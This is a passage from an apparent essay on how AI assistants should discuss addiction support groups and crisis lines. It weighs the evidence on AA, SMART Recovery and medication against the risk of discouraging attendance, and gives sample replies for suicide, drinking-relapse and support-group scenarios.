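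A fall of 7 is plausible. If telling people about the doubts reduced attendance by 0.18 standard deviations, as much as the "low" label reduced intentions in the trial by Schneider and colleagues, 40 in 100 would become about 33. That would almost exactly cancel a gain of 2 points per attender. But the trial compared "low" with "high", and hardly anyone proposes that assistants call the evidence for AA excellent, so the fall compared with saying nothing may be smaller.

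Letting people choose their own group could also keep some of them from dropping out. Of 55 people who go to a first meeting, 40 would remain if someone else picked the group and 27% dropped out, while 44 would remain if they picked it themselves and 20% dropped out. Those dropout rates fit the odds ratio from Johnson and colleagues, though it comes from other conditions and treatments. The calculation also counts everyone who skips the meeting as a loss, but some of them may have gone to a doctor for naltrexone instead.

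Better delivery may matter as much as either. If practical help raised attendance from 40 to 48 in 100, and attending still raised the sobriety rate by 10 points, the first assistant's recommendation would lead to 4.8 extra sober people per 100. A better match would achieve the same if no one were discouraged.

The calculation is different for a harmful service, because anyone the warning puts off is better off not attending. If a group tells members to stop taking methadone, an assistant shouldn't withhold a warning for fear of reducing attendance.

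### Four conversations

**A person says they will kill themselves tonight.** The three views nearly agree here, though there is still room for a choice of two services. The clinician who worried about hanging up on people suggested asking which of 988 and Crisis Text Line the person would rather use, since choosing reminds them that they have some control. An assistant could write to an American user:

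"If you've already hurt yourself, please call 911 now. If not, you can call or text 988 to reach a counsellor. Calling is usually quicker, but texting works if you can't talk. Which would you rather do? You can keep talking to me while you wait."

This is short, and it keeps the conversation open.

**A person has tried to stop drinking three times this year and asks where to go.** What the three views would each include fits in a short answer if the assistant describes the uncertainty as a reason to choose freely:

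"Do you drink every day, or get shaky when you stop? If so, it's important to see a doctor before you cut down, because stopping suddenly can be dangerous. A doctor can also prescribe medicines that help some people drink less or stay sober. Free groups help many people too. AA aims at stopping completely, and its steps refer to God. SMART Recovery is secular and welcomes people who want to cut down. We don't yet know from research which would suit you best, so I'd suggest starting with one you'd actually go to. Shall I find a meeting this week?"

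A defender of deference could fairly object that a frightened person needs one suggestion, not three. The assistant can partly address this by recommending a first step, such as calling the doctor tomorrow, and offering to help with it.

**A person asks whether AA works.** The evidence view is strongest here, because the person has asked for the research and "many experts recommend it" doesn't answer the question. "The evidence is mixed" is hardly better, because vague statements like this reduced trust the most in the experiments. The assistant should give the trial result in numbers, 42 in 100 people against 35, and explain what is being compared. Institutional consensus still helps the assistant decide which review to rely on, and, following the options view, the answer should end with a sentence on secular groups.

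When a person has tried AA and disliked it, the usual reply is to suggest a different meeting. That may be right for someone who found the room full of people twice their age, but to someone who can't accept the prayers, it will sound as if the assistant hasn't listened. The options view is strongest here, provided the assistant first asks what went wrong. A person who objected to God might try SMART Recovery or LifeRing. One who wants to cut down could ask a doctor about naltrexone, and one who hated speaking in front of strangers might prefer a counsellor.

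The worry about discouraging attendance also matters much less here, because this person is unlikely to go back to AA whatever the assistant says. They may be more discouraged by the belief that AA is the only thing that works and that they have failed at it. Telling them that people in other groups seem to do about as well, and that medicines help some people who never attend a meeting, gives them an accurate reason to try again.
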